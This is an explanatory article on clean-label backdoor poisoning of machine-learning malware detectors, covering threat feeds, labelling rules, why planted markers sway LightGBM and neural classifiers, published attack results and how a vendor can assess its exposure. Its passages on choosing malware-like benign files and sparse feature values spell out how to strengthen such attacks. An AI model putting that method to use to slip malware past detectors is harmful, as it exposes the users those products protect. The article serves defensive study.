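# Marker-based backdoors in malware detectors: how poisoned training data works and how to defend against it

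## How malware classifiers are trained and what a planted marker does

A malware classifier is a statistical model that labels files as malicious or benign. Antivirus vendors train these models on millions of example files and install them on customers' machines, where they check programs before they run. A marker-based backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants in the model through its training data. The attacker adds one fixed pattern, the marker (also called a trigger or watermark), to a number of harmless programs and gets them into the training data. The model learns to treat the marker as a sign that a file is benign, so the attacker can then get malware past it by adding the same marker. The backdoored classifier behaves much like a clean one on files without the marker.

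### From a submitted file to a verdict

Vendors draw training data for malware classifiers from threat feeds, which are streams of user-submitted files labelled by antivirus engines. VirusTotal, for example, runs some 70 antivirus products over any file a user submits, such as a developer's new build of an accounting program. It keeps a report with the file's hash (a fingerprint computed from its contents), the date of first submission and each product's verdict. Vendors rely on these feeds because they need so many files. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) puts the requirement at tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Benign software is especially hard to cover because it includes custom programs, many versions of popular ones and the output of different compilers. Vendors can add a small set of files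 they have vetted themselves, but screening the whole feed would take specialist staff and tools on a scale few could afford.

The next step turns some 70 verdicts into one label, and datasets use different rules for this. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), the paper behind the most used public dataset of Windows programs, labelled a file benign if no vendor flagged it and malicious if more than 40 did. Its successor, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), labelled a file benign only if it showed no detections in a scan at least 30 days after first submission. It labelled a file malicious once five products without known ties to one another had detected it, and discarded files that fell in between. The delay matters because products can miss malware at first. The collection includes 6,315 malicious files that only later scans detected. The accounting program draws no detections in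 the later scan, so it enters the training set as benign.

Software then converts the file into a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the file to the classifier. Some entries come straight from the file, such as its size or the number of functions it imports from system libraries. Lists of names are harder to convert because one program may import from three libraries and another from fifty, but every vector must have the same length. Anderson and Roth handled this with hashing, which uses a fixed rule to assign each library name to one of 256 slots and each function name to one of 1,024. Unrelated names can be assigned to the same slot.

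The labelled vectors go to a learning algorithm. Many of the studies on Windows files use LightGBM, which builds a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model adds the trees' outputs into a score and compares it with a threshold to classify the file as malicious or benign. Setting the threshold is a business decision, because false alarms on customers' own software are expensive. The classifier that Joyce and colleagues trained caught 94.48% of malware when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of benign files. The vendor then ships the model to classify new files.

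The classifiers described so far use static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the file in a virtual machine and records its behaviour, such as the sequence of system calls. Anderson and Roth cite computability theory to show that no static method can be right about every program, but static analysis can classify a file before it does any harm. A feature-based static classifier takes a vector like the one above, while a raw-byte classifier, usually a neural network, takes the file's bytes and learns its own representation. In Anderson and Roth's 2018 comparison, an untuned feature-based LightGBM model did better than MalConv, a raw-byte network. Research on markers has concentrated on static, feature-based classifiers because so many commercial products rely on them.

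Malware changes, so a classifier trained on older files gets worse at catching newer ones, an effect known as concept drift. Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the following 12. It held up well over that short gap, with an area under the precision-recall curve (a summary score on which 1 is perfect) of 0.9971. On 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were absent from the training data, the score was 0.8992. Part of the difference arises because those files were mixed with 303,000 benign ones, and this score falls when malware is rare. Joyce and colleagues still interpret the lower score as a real weakness on new families. Vendors therefore have to keep retraining on fresh files, but Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, point out that this retraining is itself an attack surface,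 especially when the new files come from outside feeds.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a standard vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks on machine learning by when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker finds a weakness in a trained classifier and alters a file until the classifier changes its verdict. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data to create a weakness in the classifier.

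Much of the older work on poisoning concerns attacks that simply make a model inaccurate. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, calls these attacks indiscriminate because the attacker wants as many errors as possible on ordinary inputs. A malware classifier poisoned this way would miss threats and block good software at random, and a vendor who tested it before release would probably notice. Targeted poisoning aims at particular files chosen in advance. A backdoor differs from both because its errors depend on a pattern that the attacker can add to any file later. According to Severi and colleagues, this reuse appeals to attackers because the initial work serves for many pieces of malware.

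Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training data and test data. The attacker must get marked files into the training set and later add the marker to the malware. A defender therefore has two chances to stop the attack, though most published defences focus on the training stage.

### Why the attacker leaves the labels alone

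In the simplest backdoor, the attacker also chooses the labels, putting the marker on malware and labeling it benign so that the model learns to associate the marker with benign files. A threat feed makes this difficult because antivirus engines will most likely detect any marked malware the attacker submits, and the files will enter the training set as malicious. The model would then learn to associate the marker with malware instead. Under the EMBER2024 rule, marked malware would count as benign only if about 70 products all still missed it in a scan at least 30 days after its first submission. A vendor that trains on first-day verdicts has less protection, as those 6,315 late detections show, but an attacker could hardly rely on engines missing the malware at first.

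The attacker therefore starts with benign programs and adds only the marker, so the engines correctly label them benign. This is a clean-label attack, one in which every poisoned file keeps its correct label. Severi and colleagues regard it as practically the only option for anyone who attacks through a feed. Pooled labelling doesn't defend against it, because the engines only check whether a program is harmful, and their labels are correct.

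Correct labels also make poisoned samples harder to spot. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give the example of a hateful tweet labeled "no hate speech", which a person reading the training data can see is wrong. A clean-label attack leaves no such mismatch, but it is less effective. A benign program already has plenty of ordinary features that account for its label, so the classifier relies less on the marker. *RAMP* (2026), a paper on strengthening such attacks against malware detectors, describes the same tradeoff, in which flipped labels are easier to exploit and clean labels are harder to spot.

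### The attacker's goal and how studies measure it

Write F for a classifier trained on clean data and B for the backdoored one, with 1 for malware and 0 for benign. At the level of feature vectors, a marker is a short list of features with a fixed value for each, and marking a file means that its vector takes those values. In the formulation of Severi and colleagues, the attacker wants three things to hold:

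- B(x) = F(x) for every ordinary file x;
- F(m) = 1 for every marked piece of malware m;
- B(m) = 0 for the same m.

The second condition distinguishes a backdoor from plain evasion. If the clean classifier also labeled marked malware benign, the marker would work without the poisoning. Real attacks only approximate the three conditions, so studies report how close each attack comes to meeting them.

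| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | poisoned files | all training files |
| Clean accuracy | ordinary test files with the right verdict | all ordinary test files |
| False positive rate | benign test files called malware | all benign test files |
| Attack success rate | marked malware called benign | all marked malware, or only what a clean classifier had caught |
| Poison recall | poisoned files that a filter removes | all poisoned files |

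Many papers report a backdoored classifier's accuracy on marked malware instead of the attack success rate. The classifier labels each file either malicious or benign, so the attack success rate is 1 minus this accuracy. For example, Severi and colleagues report accuracy below 3% for their most effective unrestricted attack on LightGBM, which means an attack success rate above 97%.

The subtraction is only safe if both figures refer to the same set of files. Suppose a clean classifier catches 950 of 1,000 marked malware files, and the backdoored classifier catches only 350 of those 950. The backdoored classifier misses the other 600, plus the 50 that the clean classifier also missed. Severi and colleagues count only malware that the clean classifier recognised, so by their definition accuracy is 350/950, or 36.8%, and attack success is 63.2%. Counted over all 1,000 files, attack success is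 65%. Utomo and colleagues define attack success as the fraction of marked malware that the clean model detects and the backdoored one misses, which could mean 600 out of 950 or 600 out of 1,000. The gap is small only when the clean classifier is good, so a reader comparing two papers should check the denominators first.

Poison rate can mislead in a similar way, because it depends on which files are counted. In the dataset that Severi and colleagues used, 6,000 poisoned files are 1% of the 600,000 labelled training files but 2% of the benign half, which contains all the poisoned files. Poison recall doesn't count the good files that a filter removes. A filter that deleted every file labelled benign would score 100%, so reports of recall should also give the number of good files lost.

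### Which features produced a verdict

Both attackers and defenders use feature attributions, which estimate how far each feature pushed a given verdict towards malware or towards benign. The most used attribution method in this field is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. *Poisoning static malware classification*, a set of lecture slides by Severi, Meyer and colleagues, describes the procedure in simplified form. It measures the model's output for a group of features with and without the feature in question, repeats this for all groups, and averages the differences.

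The slides illustrate it with the number of imports, the strings in the file and the entropy of a section (how random its bytes look). Here is the arithmetic for those three features with made-up scores, where a positive score means malware:

| Features supplied | none | imports | strings | entropy | imports, strings | imports, entropy | strings, entropy | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
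| Score | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Three features can be added in six orders. In two of them, imports come first and lower the score from 0 to −1. In one, imports follow only strings and again lower the score by 1. In another, they follow only entropy and lower the score from 2 to 0. In the last two, they follow both other features and lower the score from 3 to 1. The average of −1, −1, −1, −2, −2 and −2 is −1.5, which is the attribution for imports. The same calculation gives +0.5 for strings and +2 for entropy. The three attributions add up to 1, the score of the whole file, which corresponds to a probability of about 73% that the file is malware.

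The number of groups doubles with every added feature, so for vectors with thousands of entries SHAP uses approximations or shortcuts suited to a particular type of model. Severi and colleagues used one version for decision trees and another for neural networks. The −1.5 for imports describes how this classifier uses the import count in this file. It is not evidence that the program is harmless, and in a backdoored classifier a strongly benign attribution may be a result of the backdoor.

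### The datasets

Most of the results on Windows files come from two releases of EMBER. EMBER 2018 covers 1 million programs scanned in or before that year, as Loi, Borile and Ucci (2021), in *Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning*, describe it: 600,000 labelled and 200,000 unlabelled training files, with the remaining 200,000 for testing. Each has a vector of 2,381 features. It is easy to confuse with the original release, which Anderson and Roth also published in 2018 but built from files seen up to 2017. That one has 1.1 million files, and Severi and colleagues used it with 2,351 features. (The comparison table in the EMBER2024 paper gives the two sizes the other way round.)

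EMBER 2024 contains 3,238,315 files in six formats, collected between September 2023 and December 2024, and has 2,568 features. It includes a separate "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that antivirus engines did not initially detect, which tests how well a classifier detects such malware.

Drebin consists of 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign Android apps, each described by more than 545,000 yes-or-no features. Contagio has 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign PDF files, each described by 135 features. Attack results vary more from run to run on Contagio than on Drebin.

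### Where the idea came from

Poisoning attacks were studied in computer security some years before researchers in image recognition took them up. In 2006 two groups attacked systems that monitored network traffic and generated signatures for new worms. One group fed the generator noise so that it produced no useful signature. The other used "red herrings", irrelevant features added to worm samples so that the generator would include them in the signature. The attacker then left these features out of the real worm so that the signature wouldn't match it. Severi and colleagues see this second attack as the first hint that an attacker can poison training data without controlling the labels. A marker reverses the red-herring method, since the attacker teaches the classifier to treat a feature as a sign that a file is harmless and then adds that feature to malware.

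The backdoor in its present form dates from BadNets, a 2017 paper by Gu and colleagues on neural networks for image recognition. The attacker in that paper either trained the whole model for the victim or supplied a pretrained one for the victim to adapt. In 2018, groups led by Turner and by Shafahi showed that attackers could poison image classifiers using correctly labeled images.

Work on malware followed in 2019 with *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, a talk at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS). The talk identified the feeds that vendors buy from as the attacker's way in and tested the attack on EMBER. Severi and colleagues presented the full study at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2021. They argued that the BadNets attacker does not fit this industry, because security companies rarely let outsiders run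 their training. The attacker in their study does not alter the model or the labels and acts only through the files that a vendor collects.

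## How a classifier learns to treat the marker as a sign of a benign file

A classifier learns whatever separates the malicious files in its training set from the benign ones. Training uses only feature vectors and labels, so a pattern can influence the verdict even if it has nothing to do with what a program does. If nearly every training file with a certain pattern is benign, the pattern helps predict the label, and the classifier will rely on it to some degree. How much it does so depends on how many other files share the pattern and how well each poisoned file's other features already predict its label.

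### A dense group of benign files

Suppose a training set has 600,000 files, half of them benign, and 6,060 files carry the marker. The attacker supplied 6,000 of these, all benign. The other 60 are malware that happens to have the same values. About 99% of the files with the marker are therefore benign, compared with 50% of the whole set. From the marker alone, a model would estimate odds of 100 to 1 that a file is benign.

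The same effort would achieve little with a common pattern. If 60,000 benign and 60,000 malicious files already had it, adding it to another 6,000 benign files would raise the benign share of files with the pattern from 50% to about 52%.

Severi and colleagues describe the process geometrically. Each file is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the classifier's decision boundary separates the region it labels malicious from the region it labels benign. Poisoned files have identical values for the marker's features, so they form a dense cluster along those dimensions, even if they differ in every other respect. Training shifts the boundary to keep this cluster on the benign side. Nearby unmarked files and the features that the attacker left alone limit the shift. The shift is larger when there are many poisoned files, when few other files lie near them, or when the classifier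 already had little confidence in that part of the space.

A decision tree sorts files by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold, and it gives every file in the same final group the same score. If a few comparisons bring the marked files together, the group contains 6,000 benign files and 60 malicious ones, and its score is strongly benign. New malware with the marker ends up in the same group and gets the same score from that tree. Its final classification also depends on the other trees, which may use features that point towards malware.

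A routine accuracy test misses the backdoor because few ordinary malicious files contain the pattern. In the example, only 60 of the 300,000 malicious files (0.02%) had it by chance. If ordinary test files are similar, a backdoored classifier that labeled every malicious file with the pattern as benign would lose 0.01 percentage points of accuracy on a balanced test set.

### Why correct labels make the attack harder

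Counting carriers leaves out the other features, and in a clean-label attack these matter a great deal. Logistic regression is the simplest model that shows why. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features of a file to get a total s, and converts the total into a probability of malware:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Let x be 1 for a file with the marker and 0 for any other file, and let w be the marker's weight. The label y is 1 for malware and 0 for benign. Training reduces the log loss, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), which is large when the model is confident and wrong. The slope of this loss with respect to the marker's weight is

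(p − y) · x

and each training step moves the weight in the opposite direction. For a marked benign file, y is 0 and x is 1, so the slope is simply p, the file's current malware score. A file with a score of 0.02 contributes 0.02 to the push on the marker's weight, and a file with a score of 0.85 contributes 0.85.

The model soon gives most benign programs low scores because of their ordinary features. At a score of 0.02 each, 6,000 poisoned files contribute a total of 120, slightly less than 142 files with a score of 0.85 would. If the attacker could label marked malware as benign, each of those files might start with a score of 0.98 and contribute 49 times as much as a typical benign file, which is why attacks with false labels need fewer files.

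The 60 malicious carriers push the other way. Each contributes p − 1, which is only −0.02 while its score is 0.98, but the resistance grows as the marker's weight drags the score down. The weight stops moving when the two sides balance:

6,000 × (score of a poisoned file) = 60 × (1 − score of marked malware)

If the other weights stay fixed and the 6,000 poisoned files start with a score of 0.02, the marker's weight stops changing when the marked malware's score has fallen from 0.98 to about 0.82. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would still catch the malware, even though 99% of the files with the marker are benign. If the poisoned files start at 0.85 instead, the marked malware's score falls to about 0.07 and the classifier misses it.

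Real training adjusts all the weights together, which also works against the attacker. At the start, every file has a score of 0.5, so the marker receives a net push of 0.5 × (6,000 − 60), or 2,970. An ordinary feature found in 200,000 benign files and 50,000 malicious ones receives 75,000, about 25 times as much. The model therefore learns the ordinary feature much faster, and the scores of the poisoned files drop before the marker has gained much weight. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification*, give the same explanation for classifiers of networks and other graphs, where the strong ordinary patterns of the target class overshadow the marker during learning.

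When trained with the same loss as logistic regression, LightGBM also fits each new tree to p − y, and a neural network passes p − y back from the output through its layers. How much a file influences training varies by model, but a benign file that the model already confidently classifies as benign still has little influence.

### Benign files that resemble malware

Some harmless programs look suspicious. A remote-administration tool, for instance, shares many functions with spyware. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Benignware Are Alike*, proposed that an attacker should put the marker on benign files that resemble malware instead of on random benign files. The calculation above shows why this should work: the ordinary features of such a file don't fully explain its label, so using the marker improves the model's fit more.

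Utomo and colleagues tested the idea with LightGBM on part of EMBER 2018 and part of the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER 2024. Within each comparison, they kept the poison rate at 1%, built the marker by the same method, and changed only how they chose the benign files. With a marker made of rare values, attack success rose from 15.7% for random files to 99.1% for malware-like ones on EMBER 2024, and from 77.7% to 97.9% on EMBER 2018. Clean accuracy changed by no more than about 0.3 percentage points.

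These are averages of three runs, and the result for random files on EMBER 2018 was unstable, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points. There is little doubt about the direction of the effect, though, because malware-like files also worked better with each of the other seven ways of setting the marker's values. Utomo and colleagues attribute the effect to closeness to the decision boundary, which agrees with the calculation. They don't explain why random files worked so poorly on EMBER 2024. The classifier, which was also more accurate on that dataset, may have been more confident about its typical benign files and so learned less from the marker on them.

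Work outside malware detection suggests the same. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Wicked Oddities* that early clean-label attacks on deep networks chose files at random, so they needed high poison rates or failed to reach high success rates. Poisoning without a marker shows a similar pattern. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) altered benign programs to look malicious and used them to lower a detector's general performance. The altered benign programs did more damage than altered malware when the files came from several alteration methods combined, but the difference was not significant with a single method.

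A low poison rate should therefore not reassure a vendor much, because a few hundred files near the decision boundary may affect the classifier more than several thousand typical ones. If analysts can inspect only a small part of the feed, they could sensibly start with the files that are labelled benign but that the current classifier scores as probable malware. Deleting them all would be a mistake, because the classifier needs such files to avoid false alarms on similar software.

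### Rare values and familiar ones

A marker made of rare values has a strong effect on the classifier because hardly any other files share it. In the balance above, 60 malicious files with the marker were enough to limit how far its weight fell. Without any such files, nothing in the data would stop the weight from falling, although it would fall ever more slowly.

An attacker can instead build the marker from values that already occur together in benign files. The poisoned files then blend in with real software, and the marker lies in a region of the feature space that the classifier already associates with benign files. Severi and colleagues found hundreds or thousands of existing files that matched such markers, even when the markers used up to 32 features. When they chose each value separately, three or four features were enough to set the marked files apart from everything else in the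 data. That separation gives a marker its influence over the classifier, but their tests and the 2026 comparison by Utomo and colleagues both showed that it also makes the poisoned files easier to filter out.

Familiar values also make a backdoor's effect harder to measure. If a combination of values is typical of benign software, adding it to malware may fool even an unpoisoned classifier. *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a clean neural network trained on EMBER. The network detected only 19% of malware carrying a familiar-value marker of 16 features, and 44% when the marker had four. Much of that marker's success therefore didn't depend on poisoning, so measuring detection only after poisoning would overstate the backdoor's effect.

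### The 2021 experiment on EMBER

In the main experiment by Severi and colleagues, the attacker knew the model and the training data but could not control the labels. The attacker could change any of the 2,351 features, provided each new value occurred somewhere in the benign training files. The results therefore show the worst case for the defender. Attackers who could change only the features that can be altered in a working program were somewhat less successful.

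In the study, the researchers attacked a LightGBM model with 100 trees and a four-layer neural network, both trained on the original EMBER release. For each model, they varied the number of poisoned files, the number of features in the marker and how they built it. They repeated every attack five times and averaged the results.

The table shows accuracy on marked malware for the type of marker that worked best against LightGBM at eight features and a 1% poison rate. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

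| Model | Features in marker | 0.25% poisoned | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 4 | 65.9% | 55.9% | 40.3% | 20.1% |
| LightGBM | 8 | 30.9% | 10.1% | 2.8% | 0.04% |
| LightGBM | 16 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Neural network | 16 | – | 21.0% | 36.8% | 53.8% |
| Neural network | 32 | – | 13.2% | 20.4% | 28.3% |
| Neural network | 64 | – | 5.8% | 11.2% | 11.6% |
| Neural network | 128 | – | 2.4% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

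With an eight-feature marker and a 1% poison rate, LightGBM detected only 2.8% of marked malware. The backdoor had almost no effect on unmarked files. Across the attacks on LightGBM, accuracy on these files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, and the false positive rate also changed by less than 0.1 points.

The type of marker mattered most when the marker was small. With eight features and a 1% poison rate, LightGBM's accuracy on marked malware fell to 14.9% for a marker of the rarest values and 23.7% for a marker of familiar values. With 16 features, all three types brought accuracy below 0.2%. An attacker who uses familiar values to help the poisoned files blend in can therefore make up for the weaker signal with a larger marker.

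### Why the neural network depended more on marker size

Marker size mattered for both models. On LightGBM, the attacker could also make up for a small marker by poisoning more files, but on the neural network this weakened the attack. With a 16-feature marker, doubling the number of poisoned files from 3,000 to 6,000 raised the network's accuracy on marked malware from 21.0% to 36.8%, and doubling it again raised accuracy to 53.8%. The number of poisoned files made little difference for the familiar-value marker, which worked best on the network overall. At a 1% poison rate, the network's accuracy on malware with this marker was 11.1% with 16 features, 5.1% with 32 and 0.8% with 128.

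Severi and colleagues report the difference but don't test why it occurs. A likely reason is that the two models combine features differently. A tree can isolate the marked files with a few thresholds and give the whole group a benign score. A neural network adds up contributions from all its inputs, so a small marker has to outweigh many ordinary features. For example, a malware score of 0.98 corresponds to a total of about 3.9 before conversion to a probability. If each marker feature lowered the total by 0.25, it would take 16 to bring the score below 0.5. The network was also trained with dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in a layer at each step and so makes the network less likely to rely on any few units.

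Small markers can still work against neural networks. Tian and colleagues attacked a similar network on the same dataset with a marker of four features and only 30 poisoned files, and the network's accuracy on marked malware fell to 0.2%. Severi and colleagues seem to have needed large markers in 2021 because of the particular markers they used and the benign files that carried them, which they had picked at random.

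### Sparse regions of the feature space

Tian and colleagues trace the weakness to the way malware features spread out. A count of some item in a program may be close to zero in most files and run into the thousands in a few, which leaves wide ranges of values with almost no training examples. They illustrate the consequence with a classifier that has two features and separates the classes well using the first one alone. The poisoned files can then occupy three kinds of position:

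- If they look typically benign on the first feature, the classifier already gets them right and has no reason to use the second, even if their values on it are rare.
- If they look unusual on the first feature but have common values on the second, the classifier can't give those values a new meaning without misclassifying other files.
- If they look unusual on the first feature and have rare values on the second, the classifier has to use the second feature to get them right, and it can do so at no cost to other files.

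Their experiments on the neural network separate the two conditions. With 30 poisoned files and eight marker features, accuracy on marked malware was as follows:

| Marker | Poisoned files chosen for closeness to malware | Poisoned files unlike the rest of the benign class |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 type in the previous table | 54.6% | 7.0% |
| Values from sparse regions | 0.04% | 0.02% |

The choice of files made a large difference to the older marker but hardly mattered for the sparse marker, because it was so effective. Thirty files are 0.01% of the benign training files, the share the paper quotes, and 0.005% of all the labelled ones. In another test with 16 features, a single poisoned file reduced accuracy on marked malware to zero.

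Input scaling may explain part of this. Tian and colleagues adjusted each feature to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, a common step that turns a very rare value into a very large number. If a feature has one value in the poisoned files and is zero in all others, that value becomes about 141 after scaling when 30 of 600,000 files are poisoned, and about 10 when 6,000 are. In a linear model, the first training step changes a marked file's score in proportion to the number of poisoned files times the square of the scaled value. That product is about 600,000 for 30 files and 594,000 for 6,000, so the smaller group has about the same effect. This calculation is simplified, and the paper doesn't test scaling as a cause.

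When Tian and colleagues built the attack with a neural network and used it against LightGBM, a tree model, it was much less effective, and the sparse marker lost its clear advantage. They attribute this to the if-then rules that trees are built from. A rule that splits at 79.5 treats values of 80 and 800 the same, whereas in a network 800 can have ten times the effect of 80. The choice of benign files still mattered on LightGBM, which is consistent with the large effect that Utomo and colleagues later found.

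Extra poisoned files can weaken the attack. Tian and colleagues poisoned neural networks with up to 10,000 files and found that adding many typical benign files made the backdoor less effective, while adding unusual ones did little harm. The network's rising accuracies in the 2021 table fit this pattern. In logistic regression, every marked benign file pushes the marker's weight in the attacker's favour, however slightly, so that model can't explain the effect. Tian and colleagues suggest that a large number of typical files keeps the marker from gaining much influence in the network, but how this happens remains unclear.

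If sparse regions cause the vulnerability, removing them should reduce it. Tian and colleagues tested this by capping extreme values and merging thinly populated ranges with their neighbours before training, until each range held a minimum share of the files. With the minimum at 8%, the network kept a clean accuracy of 99.2%, and small numbers of poisoned files no longer produced a backdoor, even though the simulated attacker knew about the change. However, the false positive rate rose by about half, from 0.48% to 0.74%, and an attacker with more than 2,000 poisoned files could still bring accuracy on marked malware below 42%. Android app features are only present or absent, so there were no ranges to merge. The researchers could only drop features that few apps had, which improved robustness modestly.

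## Judging how exposed a training pipeline is

The strongest results so far come from simulated attackers who knew the model and its training data and could change any feature. A real attacker has to manage with less. How much less depends largely on how the vendor collects its data and ships its product, so a defender can estimate the exposure by finding out the following:

| Question | What to find out |
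|---|---|
| Who can submit files? | Whether a file from an anonymous account can reach the training set, and how many files one submitter can contribute |
| How much benign data comes from outside? | Outside benign files as a share of all training files, after sampling and removal of duplicates |
| Do outsiders know the features? | What papers, patents, log files and the installed product reveal |
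| Can outsiders query the model? | Whether a customer or trial user can get verdicts or scores, and how many |
| How often does the vendor retrain? | How long a new file waits before training, and how long it stays in the training set |

### Who can submit files

Outsiders have already used shared feeds to change what antivirus products detect. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a reprint of an August 2015 Reuters report, describes claims by two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company. They said the company had altered common, harmless programs to look infected and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal. By their account, rival products flagged the altered files and then the clean originals, because the two looked so alike. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said it had suffered false alarms itself in 2012, after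 an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal.

The evidence that files were altered is stronger than the evidence of who altered them. Dennis Batchelder, who directed anti-malware research at Microsoft, told Reuters that Microsoft's product quarantined legitimate printer code in March 2013 because it resembled an altered copy that the company had earlier ruled malicious. His team later found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look malicious. AVG's former technology chief described about four waves of such files a year for some four years, until the company filtered for them and improved its detection engine. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case.

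Kaspersky does acknowledge one open experiment from 2010, in which it uploaded harmless files to VirusTotal (20 by its own account, 10 according to Reuters). Reuters reports that Kaspersky declared the files malicious and that up to 14 companies did the same within a week and a half. The chief executive of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both firms had experimented with ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted rivals' findings.

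MITRE, a US research organisation, lists another incident in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They traced it to many closely related variants, all with the same compile time, that someone had submitted to a virus-sharing platform within a short period. Most of the variants wouldn't run, but several vendors began to classify them as that ransomware. MITRE lists the actor as unknown.

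In all these cases, products classified more files as malicious, which is the opposite of what a marker backdoor does. But the cases show that unknown people got large numbers of altered files into a shared feed and changed vendors' verdicts. An attacker using a marker needs the same access, and the poisoned files only have to be accepted as benign, which they are.

Outsiders can influence labels too, though so far not in a way that helps them get marked malware labelled benign. *Trust Under Siege*, by Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, shows that an outsider can get antivirus engines to label harmless Android apps malicious. When such apps made up 1% of a training set, they reduced the detector's performance by 15% at settings meant to give few false alarms. A vendor therefore shouldn't assume that pooled labels are safe from attackers.

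Restricting submissions to known customers would keep out anonymous uploads, but honest customers can also deliver poisoned files. Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits*, point out that an attacker could plant the marker in a widely used public code library. Software companies would then unknowingly build it into their own programs, and other people would upload those programs to the feed.

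### How much of the benign data comes from outside

The table below converts four published poison rates into numbers of files. Tian and colleagues backdoored a neural network at a rate of 0.005%, with the attacker free to choose the features. Severi and colleagues used rates of up to 2% in their main experiments. Shapira and colleagues needed 7.5% on average, and just under 4% at best, to make the classifier miss all the marked malware.

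| Training set | 0.005% | 1% | 2% | 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 files | 30 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 45,000 |
| 10 million | 500 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 750,000 |
| 100 million | 5,000 | 1 million | 2 million | 7.5 million |

The lower two rows are the realistic ones for the volumes that vendors train on. Shapira and colleagues accept that their attack would take a few million files and suggest that an attacker could submit them through a large botnet. That would be a serious undertaking, unlike submitting 5,000 files.

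The table uses the same poisoning rate for every training set size, which may overstate how many files an attacker needs to poison a larger set. The 2021 experiments on Windows files all used one training set of 600,000, so they can't show whether a set of 10 million would take 100,000 poisoned files or still only 6,000. In the logistic regression example, only the 60 malicious files that carried the marker by chance directly counteracted the poisoned files. A set of 10 million would have about 1,000 such files, and the attacker would need more poisoned files to offset them. If no malware carries the marker, a larger training set doesn't add this resistance.

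A trusted in-house collection of benign programs helps more if it replaces outside files than if it is added to them. Suppose a vendor trains on 10 million files, half of them benign and all from an outside feed. At a 1% poison rate, the attacker must supply 100,000 files, or 2% of the benign ones. If the vendor replaces 4 million of the benign files with programs it has vetted, the attacker still needs 100,000 files, but they are now 10% of the 1 million benign files from outside. A share that large is easier to notice, and analysts have fewer files to search. If the vendor instead keeps the whole feed and adds the 4 million vetted files, the training set grows to 14 million and the number of files the attacker needs rises only to 140,000.

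Replacement therefore protects better than dilution, but it rules out an attack only when almost all the benign data is trusted. To make a 1% rate impossible in this example, the vendor would have to take fewer than 100,000 benign files from outside, which is less than 2% of its benign data. Few vendors could do that and still cover the variety of software their customers use.

Random sampling also helps. If the vendor trains on one in ten of the benign files in its feed, the attacker has to submit about 1 million files to get 100,000 into the training set.

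Some developers avoid open feeds for benign files. Lan and colleagues report that these developers typically take benign Android apps from Google Play and often take Windows programs from Chocolatey, a moderated package collection. Both services screen for malware, which makes it harder for an attacker to deliver files in bulk, but the screening doesn't check for a marker. The vendor should still treat these files as outside data, though they carry less risk than anonymous uploads.

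### Whether outsiders know the features

Severi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows which features the classifier uses, and they list this as a limitation. The assumption holds for classifiers built on EMBER's features, which are public. A commercial vendor may use its own features, but two exercises in MITRE's catalogue suggest that a determined outsider could discover them. In one, researchers studied the detector made by Cylance, a security company, through its public talks and patents, then turned on detailed logging in the product and worked out which attributes improved a file's score. In the other, researchers learned what kinds of features a Kaspersky cloud model received by examining the product that extracts them on the user's computer. Both groups then got malware past the products by evasion, without any poisoning.

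Removing the feature list doesn't remove the problem either, since researchers attacked raw-byte detectors as well in 2026.

An attacker can know which features a detector uses without being able to control them. Most of EMBER's features are hashed, and editing a working program so that hashed features take chosen values is extremely difficult. Severi and colleagues discarded all the hashed features, which left 35 of the 2,351. They also dropped features whose values depend on several others, leaving 17 that they could set in arbitrary Windows programs.

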